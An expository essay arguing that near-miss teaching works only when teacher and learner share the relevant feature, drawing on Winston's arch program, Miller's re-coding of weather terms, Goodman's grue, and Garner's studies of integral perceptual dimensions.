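# Why near-miss teaching presupposes a shared feature vocabulary

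## Winston's arch program and what it was given in advance

In artificial intelligence and the study of human learning, a near miss is an example that just fails to belong to a category, chosen by a teacher so that the learner can see why it fails. The idea entered AI with Patrick Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). Winston's program learned what an arch is from a few scenes made of children's blocks.

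Someone who has never seen an arch learns little from a single example. Its colour, its height, the number of blocks and the gap in the middle are all visible, and any of them might be what makes it an arch. A bicycle, shown as a non-arch, doesn't help either, because it differs from the arch in nearly every way. The same three blocks with the top one lying on the floor are far more useful, because only one thing has changed and it must therefore matter.

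Whether two scenes differ in "only one thing" depends on how they are described. A person looking at the blocks may count one difference, while a digital camera registers a change at many thousands of points. A teacher and a learner may also describe the same scenes differently.

A *feature* is a respect in which scenes can be described as alike or different, such as colour or "supports". A *feature vocabulary* is the set of features in which a teacher or learner describes scenes. A *contrast pair* is two examples shown together, typically one that fits the concept or goal and one that does not. A *near miss* is a negative example that differs from a positive one in exactly one feature of some stated vocabulary. The whole argument depends on the phrase "of some stated vocabulary". The *target feature* is the one the teacher means the contrast to single out.

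If the number of differences between two examples depends on the vocabulary used to describe them, near-miss teaching requires a learner that already has the relevant feature. The contrast can show the learner which of its features matters, but it cannot supply a missing one. The same requirement would apply well beyond toy blocks. People also convey goals to AI systems by contrasting what they want with what they do not want, and the features inside those systems may not be the ones people use.

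### The arch, one example at a time

The arch is two upright blocks with a third lying across them. Winston acknowledges in *Lecture 15*, a class he taught at MIT decades after the thesis, that architects would call it a post and lintel. The program turns the scene into a network in which nodes stand for the blocks and labelled links for the relations between them. Two links marked "support", for example, connect the posts with the top. This network is the first model of an arch. It does not mark which of its details are essential, so any of them might be.

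The next example is a near miss, with the same blocks but the top no longer resting on the posts. The program describes this scene as a network too, compares it with the model, and detects that the support links are missing. It therefore treats those links as essential and relabels them "must support" in the model. In a second near miss, the top is back in place but the posts are pushed together. The new network contains "touch" links that the model lacks, so the program adds "must not touch" to the model.

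The remaining examples are all genuine arches, and they make the model more general. The first has a red top. The model had already recorded the top as white, although Winston did not draw that link on the board, and it now allows red or white. The next has a blue top. Since the examples now cover all three colours in this world, the program lets the colour link point to a marker meaning "anything". In the last example, a wedge replaces the brick on top. The program consults a tree of categories, in which brick and wedge both fall under "block", blocks under "toy", and toys under "physical object". It generalises only to "block", the lowest category that includes both.

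Winston credits Ryszard Michalski, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Illinois, with naming these moves require link, forbid link, extend set, drop link, and climb tree. He also points out that near misses always narrow the model and positive examples always widen it. Each example teaches something definite, which made the method attractive then and still did when he was lecturing to students used to neural networks that need thousands of examples.

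An account from the time, Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), puts the touching posts first and the missing support second. Its tree of categories also differs. In that tree, the smallest class containing both brick and wedge is "prism", and a pyramid on top would have made the program generalize to "object". The program's final description of the top of an arch therefore depends partly on which categories somebody had put in the tree.

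### What the program had before the first lesson

Winston tells his students that anyone writing such a program should move from the picture to symbols as fast as possible. This step is important because the symbolic description makes support and contact explicit and leaves out surface blemishes and the blocks' heights and materials. According to Minsky and Papert, the program could recognise contact, support and some other relations of position "from the start", and it used an earlier program, Adolfo Guzman's SEE, to find the separate bodies in a scene.

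The first near miss changed the status of a support link that was already in the network. Neither it nor any later near miss taught the program what support is. Without that link, the program's descriptions of the arch and the collapsed arch would have differed in some other way or been identical.

The number of differences also depends on the vocabulary. Taking the top off the posts removes two support links, one for each post. Winston treats this as a single kind of difference "with two manifestations", which is reasonable when both links have the same name. A vocabulary with separate features for "the left post supports the top" and "the right post supports the top" would yield two differences, and the learner would have to determine whether an arch needs both. Moving the top block to the floor also lowers it, which would be a further difference for any learner that records height, but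 this program did not record it.

Minsky and Papert give two examples in which the differences the program finds do not depend on how different the scenes look. In one, everything on the left in the first scene is on the right in the second, and everything in front is behind, so the scenes differ throughout when compared link by link. If the program can also represent left/right and front/behind as reversals about a vertical axis, it can account for all those differences as a single rotation. Elsewhere they describe two figures that look quite unlike each other but produce exactly the same network, because the links record only relative position.

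*Selecting Appropriate Representations for Learning from Examples* attributes the arch program's success to a good fit between vocabulary and concept: a structural description suits arches, and simple features such as touching separate them from non-arches. Such a fit is easy to overlook when someone has arranged it in advance. Flann and Dietterich, who wrote the paper, compare the program with Ross Quinlan's work on chess endgames. Quinlan wanted a program to learn which positions are lost within a few moves. He spent two man-months designing and testing a vocabulary for the board, and the program then needed at least 334 training positions. The lost positions share an outcome, which is hard to express in terms of where the pieces stand.

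The features did not fully suit even the arch. Minsky and Papert remark that the learned description contains no explicit idea of a passage or hole, although the hole is what matters to a child who wants to drive a toy car through. More near misses of the same sort would not have added that idea. *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures* (Freiling, 1973) proposed improving the program by representing what objects are for, which amounts to giving it more features.

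The program's vocabulary could grow, however. Once the program had learned "arch", it could use arches as units in describing later scenes. Minsky and Papert give the example of a nine-block structure that the program would earlier have described as a useless tangle of relations but could now describe compactly. This is an early instance of a learner building a feature and then using it. But the new feature was a combination of old ones, and the teacher could teach it only because the teacher and the program already shared those.

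### When the examples differ in several ways

Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, explains why negative examples are harder to learn from than positive ones. A positive example may differ from the model in any number of features, because the model should tolerate all of those differences. When a negative example differs in several features, any of them might explain why it fails. Even after the program has settled on one, there may be several ways to tighten it in the category tree. Winston therefore admitted only near misses as negative examples. Porter says this rule "mitigates" the problems, which seems about right.

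Where ambiguity remained, the program picked the explanation that its heuristics rated best, and if a later example contradicted that choice, it went back and tried another. The rating needed a ranking of features. According to Minsky and Papert, the program acts on the "most prominent" difference between the collapsed scene and the arch, and in the blocks world support and contact ought to outrank colour, particular shapes and relations like "to the right of". They add that a different ranking might be essential in other domains, "lest learning be slow or simply wrong". The builder therefore had to supply both the features and some sense of which ones a teacher was likely to be talking about.

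The program also had to work out which block in one scene corresponded to which block in the other. Finding the best match between two networks is, in general, computationally intractable. Porter notes that Winston set aside the problem of multiple possible matches by expecting the teacher to keep the differences small. Before comparing four learning algorithms of the period, Porter assumes for all of them that the description language is adequate for describing the examples and the concepts. Researchers openly stated this precondition as a premise and studied what happens once it holds.

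The teacher's careful ordering of examples also turned out to be unnecessary. Minsky and Papert warn that examples in the wrong order could put the program, or a child, "irreparably off the track". Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, show that a better method removes this danger. Their learner keeps two boundaries for each feature instead of a single guess. The lower boundary covers what the positive examples have already established, and the upper one marks how general the concept can still be. Positive examples move only the lower boundary, and negative examples move only the upper one. The same set of examples gives the same result in any order, and if all the positive ones come first, the learner never has to backtrack. Under suitable assumptions and with enough data, it provably arrives at the right concept. But the analysis assumes that the learner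 already has the hierarchy of features in which the boundaries move, so the proof doesn't cover a teacher who relies on distinctions missing from that hierarchy.

### What teacher and student may assume of each other

In his lecture, Winston says teaching depends on covenants between teacher and student. The teacher should know what the student already knows. Winston pictures this knowledge as a wavefront advancing through a network of linked ideas. If a mistake concerns something far behind the front, the teacher reminds the student of it. If it depends on something far ahead, the teacher says they will get to it later. The teacher should teach when the mistake is at the front. The teacher should also know how the student learns, since a computer can take in a whole batch of examples at once and a child with limited memory cannot.

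He calls these covenants felicity conditions. Kurt VanLehn's *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (1983) brought the term into this field from linguistics. Speakers follow tacit conventions about the order and form of what they say, which help listeners put the right ideas together. VanLehn asked whether lesson sequences have similar conventions and found three for the mathematical procedures he studied. One is that a lesson introduces exactly one new branch of a procedure, which closely resembles the near-miss rule. He tested the theory against data from several thousand students and required it to reproduce their characteristic mistakes as well as their successes. One such mistake comes from leaving out a step when borrowing across a zero, so that 305 − 117 comes out as 98. A student who does this is faithfully following a definite procedure that differs from the one the teacher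 meant.

Felicity conditions let a learner infer more than the examples alone would support. If the student can trust the teacher to change only what matters, the student can infer that whatever changed matters. This inference is reliable only to the extent that the teacher and student agree on what changed.

For his master's project under Winston, Jake Barnwell built these conventions into STUDENT, a program that learns concepts such as revenge from short English sentences (*Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, 2018). His version of the covenant forbids examples with coincidental features. For instance, a teacher should not introduce rectangles with a square, or teach the colour red by writing the word RED in red ink.

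STUDENT starts from one positive sentence and treats it, word for word, as the concept. Every later example must require exactly one change to the model. To check this, the program searches through sequences built from eight permitted kinds of change, each with a weight, and stops when the total exceeds 1. Replacing one word's category adds 0.98. If the model is "Mary harms Bob" and the teacher offers "John harms Sue", two replacements are needed, for a total of about 2. STUDENT then learns nothing and reports to the teacher that the example was not a near miss. Winston's program would have generalised over both names at once. Barnwell's stricter rule is an improvement because it alerts the teacher to this kind of bad lesson.

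However, the report relies on STUDENT's own count of the differences, and STUDENT's features were supplied in advance. They include sentence structure from a parser and word categories from WordNet, a lexical database. One of Barnwell's examples shows why this matters, although he uses it to illustrate something else. A teacher explaining physical activity gives "John throws Mary" as a positive case and "John throws Mary under the bus" as a negative one, because the second sentence is an idiom for betrayal. The example passes the test because only one phrase has been added. STUDENT concludes that phrases beginning with "under" are forbidden, so it would then reject "John throws Mary under the stars". Barnwell lists this rigidity among the drawbacks of his design. He also warns that the program is likely to fail if the teacher breaks the covenant. Here the teacher changes only one thing, and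 for a good reason, but STUDENT still learns the wrong rule and gives no error message.

### The argument stated exactly

Minsky and Papert come close to stating the general point in a passage about children. A typical five-year-old, shown a row of eggs spread out beside a row of egg-cups, says that there are more eggs. One could explain to the child that *spatially* there are more eggs but *numerically* there are just as many. They observe that this explanation begs the question. The child does not yet firmly distinguish the spatial from the numerical, and a child who could use that distinction well would not need the lesson.

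A contrast pair teaches a target feature when the learner's descriptions of the two examples differ in that feature and no other.

The teacher and learner need to share only *t*, not a whole vocabulary, but every other feature the learner has must stay the same across this particular pair. The learner has *t* if one of its features, whatever its name, sorts scenes the way the teacher's does, at least over the scenes that will come up later. The teacher can ignore differences that the learner does not register. For example, a change in lighting between two photographs does not matter if the learner has no feature for lighting.

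A learner may also reach the right answer when Δ is too large. It might rank its features as Winston's program did, which works only if the ranking suits the teacher's purposes. A second pair might also rule out the rival features, but only if they vary separately in that pair. Neither method works if *t* is missing.

A pair that is a perfectly good near miss for the teacher can fail in three ways.

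- In an *invisible contrast*, the two examples differ for the teacher and are identical in the learner's vocabulary. Δ is empty.
- An *ambiguous contrast* differs in one feature for the teacher and in several for the learner.
- In a *misread contrast*, the examples differ in one feature for both, and the learner's feature is not the teacher's.

"Under the bus" was a misread contrast. The teacher's feature was whether anyone literally throws anybody, and STUDENT's was the presence of a preposition.

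Suppose someone wants a household robot to leave mugs on coasters and shows it two photographs of a table. The first shows the goal, with the mug on its coaster, and the second shows a case that doesn't meet the goal, with the mug beside the coaster. To the person, the photographs differ in one feature, whether the mug is on the coaster.

If the robot describes a scene by listing the objects in it, both photographs get the description "table, mug, coaster". The robot then has one description with two opposite labels, and it can't register any movement of the mug as progress. A program can at least detect this contradiction.

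A robot with a richer description has the opposite problem. It may register that the mug is on the coaster, but also that the mug is nearer the middle of the table, sits a few millimetres higher and hides the pattern printed on the coaster. All of these changed together when the person moved the mug, so the robot might learn to put mugs on coasters or merely to put them in the middle of tables. A program like STUDENT would count the differences and report the ambiguity. The person could then take another pair of photographs with the coaster near the edge of the table, which would remove the ambiguity about position. The hidden pattern is harder to separate from being on the coaster, because a mug that sits squarely on a coaster covers part of the pattern wherever the coaster is.

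Now suppose the robot's vocabulary contains the objects and whether something covers each one, but no relation of one thing resting on another. The photographs then differ in exactly one of its features, since the coaster is partly covered in the first and in full view in the second. The robot misreads this contrast and learns that the coaster should be covered. Like Winston's program, it has learned something definite from a single pair, and it has no contradiction or surplus of differences to alert it to the mistake. It will do well as long as mugs are the only things that cover coasters, but it would also accept a newspaper dropped over the coaster with the mug standing on the bare wood. The person would need a third photograph showing that arrangement to discover the error.

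## The same pair described in two vocabularies

The robot that learned to cover coasters had no feature for one thing resting on another. Even if a learner records everything the teacher records, its near misses might not match the teacher's, because two vocabularies can carry the same information about every scene and still give different counts of how many features separate a pair.

The proof came out of a dispute about scientific progress. Philosophers of science wanted to say that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and Karl Popper had offered a definition. In 1974 the Czech logician Pavel Tichý and Popper's collaborator David Miller published separate criticisms of that definition in the same volume of a journal (Raclavský, 2014, *Derivation Systems and Verisimilitude*). Tichý proposed counting a theory's mistakes instead, using the weather as his example, and Miller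 redescribed the same weather in a different vocabulary.

### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Tichý's example describes the weather by three features: hot (otherwise cold), rainy (otherwise dry) and windy (otherwise still). These give eight possible states. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. A forecaster who predicted cold, rainy and windy weather made one mistake, and one who predicted cold, dry and still weather made three.

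The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness explains Miller's objection with two invented adjectives. Weather is *Minnesotan* when it is hot if and only if it is rainy, which means either hot and rainy or cold and dry. It is *Arizonan* when it is hot if and only if it is windy. Someone could describe every day as hot or not, Minnesotan or not, and Arizonan or not without losing any information. For example, a day that is cold and Minnesotan must be dry.

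| State in ordinary terms | Differences from today | Same state in Miller's terms | Differences from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (today) | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| hot, rainy, still | 1 | hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 |
| hot, dry, windy | 1 | hot, not Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |
| hot, dry, still | 2 | hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
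| cold, rainy, still | 2 | cold, not Minnesotan, Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The forecaster who made one mistake in ordinary terms made three in Miller's, and the forecaster who made three now made one. Logic alone gives no reason to treat either set of words as basic. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial because it is defined from "hot" and "rainy", but "rainy" can equally be defined from "hot" and "Minnesotan", since rainy weather is weather that is hot if and only if it is Minnesotan.

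Suppose a teacher uses the ordinary vocabulary and a learner uses Miller's. To teach "hot", the teacher pairs a hot, rainy, windy day with a cold, rainy, windy one. This is a near miss for the teacher because the days differ only in "hot". The learner registers three differences and can't tell which of them matters, even though its vocabulary also includes "hot". To isolate "hot" for this learner, the teacher would have to pair the hot, rainy, windy day with a cold, dry, still one. That pair would seem unhelpful to the teacher, because the days differ in all three of the teacher's features.

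Teaching "rainy" goes worse. The teacher pairs a hot, rainy, windy day with a hot, dry, windy one. The learner registers exactly one difference, whether the weather is Minnesotan, and concludes that this is what counts. It then gets every hot day right, because "Minnesotan" and "rainy" coincide on hot days, but every cold day wrong, because Minnesotan weather on a cold day is dry. The learner misreads the contrast despite having complete information throughout.

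Twelve pairs of days differ in a single ordinary feature: four in heat, four in rain and four in wind. This learner can distinguish the days in every pair, because it never gives two different days the same description. But none of the pairs teaches it what the teacher intends, because the four heat pairs are ambiguous to it and it misreads the other eight.

Suppose the learner takes every concept to be a list of features that must be present or absent. Further examples can then teach it "hot" in either vocabulary. The teacher presents two hot days, one rainy and windy and the other dry and still, and then a cold, rainy, windy day as the near miss. For "rainy", the teacher presents a hot, rainy, windy day and a cold, rainy, still one as positive examples, with a hot, dry, windy day as the near miss. A learner with the ordinary vocabulary can learn "rainy" from these. In Miller's terms, the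 two positive examples have only "Arizonan" in common, and the near miss is Arizonan too, so no list of requirements fits. This learner can at least detect that no list fits, but it needs a new kind of rule or a new feature to get any further.

The effect also occurs with features that aren't yes-or-no. Miller (1975) extended the argument to numerical predictions in *The accuracy of predictions*, and Fitelson's *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* applies a variant of it to degrees of belief. For example, two moving objects can legitimately be described by their two velocities or by the average of those velocities and the gap between them. If someone speeds up only the first object, a learner that records the velocities registers one change, while a learner that records the average and the gap registers two.

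### How often a near miss survives a change of vocabulary

Miller's vocabulary is one of many alternatives, and for three features a large family of them is easy to count. In a *linear re-coding*, each new feature depends on whether an odd or an even number of certain old features are present. "Minnesotan" qualifies, because weather is Minnesotan when it has both or neither of "hot" and "rainy". Three old features yield seven yes-or-no questions of this kind: three about single features, three about pairs, and one about all three. The count ignores swapping "yes" and "no" in a question, because that doesn't change whether two days differ.

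A vocabulary consists of three questions whose answers together identify the day. There are 35 ways to choose three questions from seven. In seven of these trios, the answers to two questions determine the answer to the third, as "hot" and "rainy" determine "Minnesotan". That leaves 28 vocabularies.

Algebra gives the same number. Each vocabulary can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix of zeros and ones, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The vocabulary preserves all the information if the matrix is invertible. The top row can be anything except all zeros, which allows 7 possibilities. The middle row must also differ from the top one, which allows 6. The bottom row must also differ from those two and from their sum, which allows 4. This gives 7 × 6 × 4 = 168 invertible matrices. That total counts each vocabulary six times, once for each order of its three features, so there are 168 / 6 = 28 vocabularies.

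The teacher's near miss for "hot" pairs the hot, rainy, windy day with the cold, rainy, windy one. Three of the seven questions have the same answer on both days: whether it is rainy, whether it is windy, and whether those two answers match. The other four have different answers. The days differ in only one feature if the vocabulary contains one of those four questions and two of the other three. There are 4 × 3 = 12 such vocabularies. In another 12 the days differ in two features, and in the remaining 4 they differ in all three. These totals are the same for any two different days, since three questions always have the same answer on both days and four have different answers.

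For *n* features, write the differences between two scenes as a string of *n* digits, with a 1 for each feature that differs. Distinct scenes never produce a string of zeros, so 2^n − 1 strings are possible. For any two of these strings, some re-coding turns one into the other, and it follows that each string occurs equally often across the whole family of re-codings. Exactly *n* strings contain a single 1. The share of vocabularies in which a given pair is a one-feature contrast is therefore

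n / (2^n − 1).

With three yes-or-no features, 12 of the 28 possible pairs of scenes, or 3/7, differ in exactly one feature. With ten, the share falls to 10/1,023, about 1%, and two scenes differ in about five features on average.

Even these figures overstate how often the lesson succeeds, because the single difference may be in the wrong feature. Of the 12 vocabularies that make the weather pair a one-feature contrast, three isolate "hot", three "Minnesotan", three "Arizonan", and three the question about all three features. The lesson therefore succeeds in only 3 of the 28 vocabularies. With ten features, 512 different questions separate the two scenes, and the teacher means one of them. Dividing the 1% by 512 leaves about one vocabulary in 52,000.

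### What a single contrast settles

Near misses are also scarce from the teacher's side. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2^n scenes, and each has *n* neighbours that differ from it in one feature. That makes n·2^(n−1) one-feature pairs, counting each pair once, out of 2^n(2^n − 1)/2 possible pairs. For ten features, that is 5,120 out of 523,776. The share is again n/(2^n − 1), so a teacher who picked pairs at random would pick a near miss about once in a hundred tries. A teacher who picks carefully but in a vocabulary unrelated to the learner's does no better on average.

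How much a learner gets from a near miss also depends on which concepts it considers likely beforehand. If a concept can be any selection from the eight weather states, there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. Once the teacher has labelled one state as belonging and another as not belonging, 64 concepts remain, and each of the other six states belongs to exactly half of them. A learner that considers all 256 concepts equally likely has therefore learned about only the two labelled states. It would have learned just as much from two states that differ in every feature, so a near miss gives this learner no advantage over any other contrast.

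The advantage appears only when the learner limits the concepts it will consider, and that limit has to be expressed in some vocabulary. Suppose the learner considers only conjunctions, in which each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. Three features give 27 such conjunctions. A hot, rainy, windy day as the positive example leaves 8, and a cold, rainy, windy day as the near miss leaves 4, all of which require heat. If the learner instead considers only conjunctions of Miller's features, the same two days leave 7 conjunctions, some of which don't mention heat.

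In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) report that a teacher who chooses examples well can convey any conjunction drawn from six shared features with at most seven examples. The general formula, which they take from Goldman and Kearns, is the smaller of *r* + 2 and *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of features and *r* is the number that matter. The teacher first gives two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, which shows that none of those features matters, and then gives one near miss for each relevant feature. If all the features matter, the second positive example is unnecessary.

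Random examples are far less efficient. Under the standard bound, 96 are enough to give a 95% chance of learning a rule that is wrong on at most a tenth of cases. The bound covers the worst case, so a learner may need fewer, but it guarantees only an approximately correct rule. If the learner picks the examples and asks the teacher to label them, it needs between 10 and 64 questions to identify the rule exactly, according to Cakmak and Thomaz.

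Good teaching cuts the number of examples needed from 96 to seven, but most of the possible concepts are ruled out before the first example is shown. Six yes-or-no features yield 64 scenes and so 2^64 possible concepts, about 18 quintillion. Assuming that the concept is a conjunction of these particular six features cuts that to 729, so the seven examples are needed only to identify which of the 729 is correct.

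### Ugly ducklings and grue emeralds

Counting every possible property would avoid the choice of vocabulary, but it would also make every pair of things equally similar, as the pattern recognition theorist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. If any selection from the eight weather states counts as a property, there are 256 properties. Hot, rainy, windy weather and cold, rainy, windy weather share 64 of them and both lack another 64. Each also has 64 that the other lacks, so the two states differ in 128 properties, as do any other two states. The result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because, by this measure, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. A learner that gave equal weight to every property would have no near misses to learn from, because every pair of examples would differ in half of the properties.

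The American philosopher David Lewis made the same observation without restricting it to a finite number of things. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. He concludes that properties in this sense can't account for resemblance, since "too much structure is no better than none" for drawing distinctions.

Nelson Goodman's "grue" is the best-known case of the difficulty. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence for "all emeralds are green" fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

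"Grue" is constructed like "Minnesotan", with a chosen date in place of heat. If everything is either green or blue, a thing is grue when it is green if and only if someone examines it before the date. The weather teacher could correct the misreading by including cold days in the lesson, but a teacher who contrasts a green stone with a blue one cannot include a stone that nobody will examine until the lessons are over. If the date falls after the last lesson, every pair in the lessons that separates green from not-green also separates grue from not-grue. A learner that had picked up "grue" would pass every test during training and fail afterwards.

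In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) proves a general result that includes grue as one instance. Given two hypotheses and a body of evidence with no logical ties among them, he constructs a language, as expressive as the original, in which swapping certain predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. A method of inference that treated all predicates alike would have no basis for preferring either hypothesis, so any method that prefers one must favour some properties over others before the evidence arrives. He pictures the evidence as a circle on a map of possibilities, which excludes whatever lies outside but does not rank what lies inside. The labelled weather contrast likewise leaves 64 concepts possible without ranking them.

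### Can nature supply the vocabulary?

People do learn from near misses, so something must narrow the choice. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that part of it is inborn. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), he points out that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without an inborn sense of which qualities are similar, he argues, all stimuli would be equally similar to the circle, and the animal could never form a habit. In another passage, reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he attributes this sense of similarity to natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature, and adds that it changes as people mature and as science develops.

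Quine's account gives good reason to expect a human teacher and a human child to divide up a scene in much the same way, because they share an ancestry and an environment and have similar senses. It gives less reason to expect this of a learner with a different history. A category's usefulness in evolution also doesn't guarantee that it is scientifically tidy. Titelbaum's example is "odourless", which must have seemed a perfectly natural category for much of human history. The chemicals that a human nose can detect turn out to have almost nothing else in common.

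Lewis looked for the restriction in the world itself. He proposed that a small minority of the countless properties are *natural*. On his view, things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties explain what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, and green is more natural than grue. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of "negatively charged", which Lewis would call far more natural than "negatively charged or part of a spoon". They also report that some philosophers consider the whole notion a serious mistake.

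If Lewis is right, Miller's symmetry is only a symmetry of logic, and "rainy" may be a better feature than "Minnesotan". That would be a real reply to Miller, but it has two drawbacks as help for a teacher. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that Lewis gave the methods of physics a central role in identifying the perfectly natural properties, and that nobody should expect a list until physicists have something like a final theory. Second, much of what people want to teach, such as "on its coaster" and "revenge", is far from physics and unlikely to be on the list. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman and holds that there are only *relevant* kinds, many of which people have devised for some purpose. On that view, a learner that didn't share the purpose would have no particular reason to share the kind.

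Lewis also applied naturalness to the contents of thought. Someone doing sums might intend to add, or might intend to "quadd", an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever any of the numbers exceeds some bound. The person's behaviour so far fits both. Lewis answers that adding is the more natural operation, so an interpreter should take the person to be adding unless there is some special reason to think otherwise. This is a principle for deciding what a thinker means. A teacher also worries about what the learner will do with large numbers, and the naturalness of addition doesn't guarantee that the learner will add them.

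Titelbaum argues that learning from experience which properties are natural would be circular, because the learner must already know which properties to trust in reading the evidence. Adjusting the list of properties and the conclusions to each other doesn't help either. If this process always ends with the same list wherever it starts, then it was already treating green and grue differently. Titelbaum concludes that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to something the reasoner brings to it, such as a language or a set of prior probabilities.

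Titelbaum's opponents can answer that a reasoner may use the right properties without being able to tell that they are right. He finds this hard to believe but admits he has no conclusive argument against it. The answer is good enough for near-miss teaching, because the learner only has to have the features the teacher is using and doesn't have to justify them. The teacher's difficulty is finding out whether the learner has them.

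In another reply, Tichý denied that "hot, rainy, windy" and "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" express the same possibility. On this view, a possibility is defined partly by which other possibilities are next to it, and the two vocabularies give each state different neighbours. The two counts of mistakes then don't contradict each other, because they concern different things. The encyclopedia entry on truthlikeness objects that people with different vocabularies might then have no common measure of their success. The reply changes very little for teaching, because teacher and learner still face the same weather and the learner still takes an umbrella on the wrong days.

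Simplicity depends on the vocabulary too, so a learner cannot avoid the problem by preferring the concept with the shortest definition. "Minnesotan" takes more words to define than "rainy" in ordinary terms but fewer in Miller's. An if-and-only-if definition is not a sign of artificiality either. Titelbaum points out that "bilaterally symmetrical" is just as complex when defined through "has a fin on the left" and "has a fin on the right", and biologists use it happily. For centuries, Aristotelian physics included a notion of natural motion that was straight below the moon and circular above it.

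If two languages can both express any computation, their shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a manual for translating between them. This limits how much the choice of language can matter, and with abundant data the effect is negligible. But near-miss teaching relies on one or two examples, and with so few, that fixed amount can easily exceed the difference in length between the candidate concepts' descriptions.

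A more promising idea, suggested by the encyclopedia entry, is that causal relations might indicate which features are genuine. The weather example shows how this could work. A heater in a greenhouse changes the temperature but not the rain or wind. In Miller's terms, it changes all three features. To change only Miller's "hot", someone would have to change the heat, rain and wind together. A learner that can act, or watch others act, could therefore prefer features that individual actions change one at a time. This preference is still a bias that comes before the evidence, as Titelbaum's theorem requires, but it is very general, and builders could install it without listing the features in advance.

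### Why real learners are not random re-codings

The 1% figure for ten features is a worst case in which the learner's vocabulary is unrelated to the teacher's, so the teacher has no help beyond chance. An adversary who knew which pair the teacher would use could reduce the chance to zero by choosing a vocabulary in which that pair differs in several features. The 1% figure would be an absurd forecast for actual learners. With ten features, a typical feature in a random re-coding depends on whether an odd or even number of about five unrelated things are present. Eyes, thermometers and cameras don't respond to the world that way, and a learner that has to predict anything would seldom find such a feature useful.

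The calculation also treats all scenes as equally common and all features as equally prominent, but real scenes are full of regularities. Learners that encounter the same regularities, through similar senses or human-produced data, may develop some of the same features. Experiments are needed to determine how far neural networks do this.

Modest overlap may not be enough, however. Miller's vocabulary keeps "hot" unchanged, preserves all the information, and replaces the other two features with simple combinations of the original three. Eight of the teacher's twelve near misses are still one-feature contrasts in this vocabulary, but the learner misreads all eight.

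## Colours and shapes that people cannot take apart

Miller built his weather vocabulary to make a point about logic, but human perception also combines features in ways a teacher may not expect. A printer can lighten a patch of colour without changing its saturation, meaning how vivid or greyish it is. An instrument would register one difference between the two patches, but a person glancing at them sees two different colours and may not be able to say straight away what changed.

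People also have trouble separating weight from size. When two objects have equal mass but different sizes, people consistently report that the larger one is much lighter, even if they know about the illusion. *The Many Faces of Garner Interference* (Burns, 2014) recounts an explanation by Bingham, Schmidt and Rosenblum, who found the same relation between size and weight when people chose the object they expected to throw furthest. On this account, people who try to judge an object's weight are perceiving how well they could throw it. If a teacher hands someone two boxes that differ only in size, the boxes will therefore seem to differ in weight too.

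### Sorting cards by brightness

Psychologists call a feature with a range of values, such as brightness, a *dimension*. In 1970 Wendell Garner and Gary Felfoldy devised a way to measure whether people can attend to one dimension and ignore another. They combined two values of each of two dimensions to make four kinds of card, then asked people to sort decks of these cards into two piles as fast as they could. The table shows the decks for sorting by brightness and compares the sorting times.

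| Deck | Cards in the deck | Both dimensions in one chip | Each dimension in its own chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | light and dark, all equally vivid | baseline | baseline |
| Redundant | light and vivid, dark and greyish | faster | no reliable difference |
| Filtering | all four combinations | slower | no reliable difference |

In all three decks, brightness alone determines the right pile, so someone who could look at brightness by itself would need the same time for each deck. With single colour chips, saturation helped people when it changed in step with brightness and slowed them when it varied independently. Brightness had the same effects when they sorted by saturation. The slowing is now called *Garner interference*.

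On the two-chip cards, one chip varied in brightness and the other in saturation, an arrangement Hyman and Well had used two years earlier. With these cards, the times for the three decks no longer differed reliably. People could ignore saturation when it varied in a different chip, but not when it varied in the chip they were judging.

Dimensions are *integral* when people perceive them as a whole, as with the brightness and saturation of a single colour chip. They are *separable* when people can attend to each one on its own, as with the size of a circle and the angle of a line drawn from its centre.

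People can combine separable dimensions if they have time. Flowers (1974), in *The effect of simultaneous and sequential presentation of stimulus dimensions*, asked four graduate students to identify fifteen levels of colour from a patch that varied in brightness, a patch that varied in hue, or both. When both patches appeared together for a tenth of a second, the students got 54.7% right, hardly better than the 52.8% they got with brightness alone. When they saw the patches one after the other for two seconds each, they got 69.2% right, against 58.4% for brightness alone.

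Some pairs of dimensions are neither integral nor separable. Pomerantz and Garner made figures from two parentheses, each of which could face left or right. People couldn't attend to one parenthesis and ignore the other, but they gained nothing when the two varied together. Burns suggests that they may have been responding to whether the parentheses faced each other to form a closed figure, a feature the experimenters had not set out to vary. A teacher who turned one parenthesis round to teach its direction might therefore teach the learner "closed" instead.

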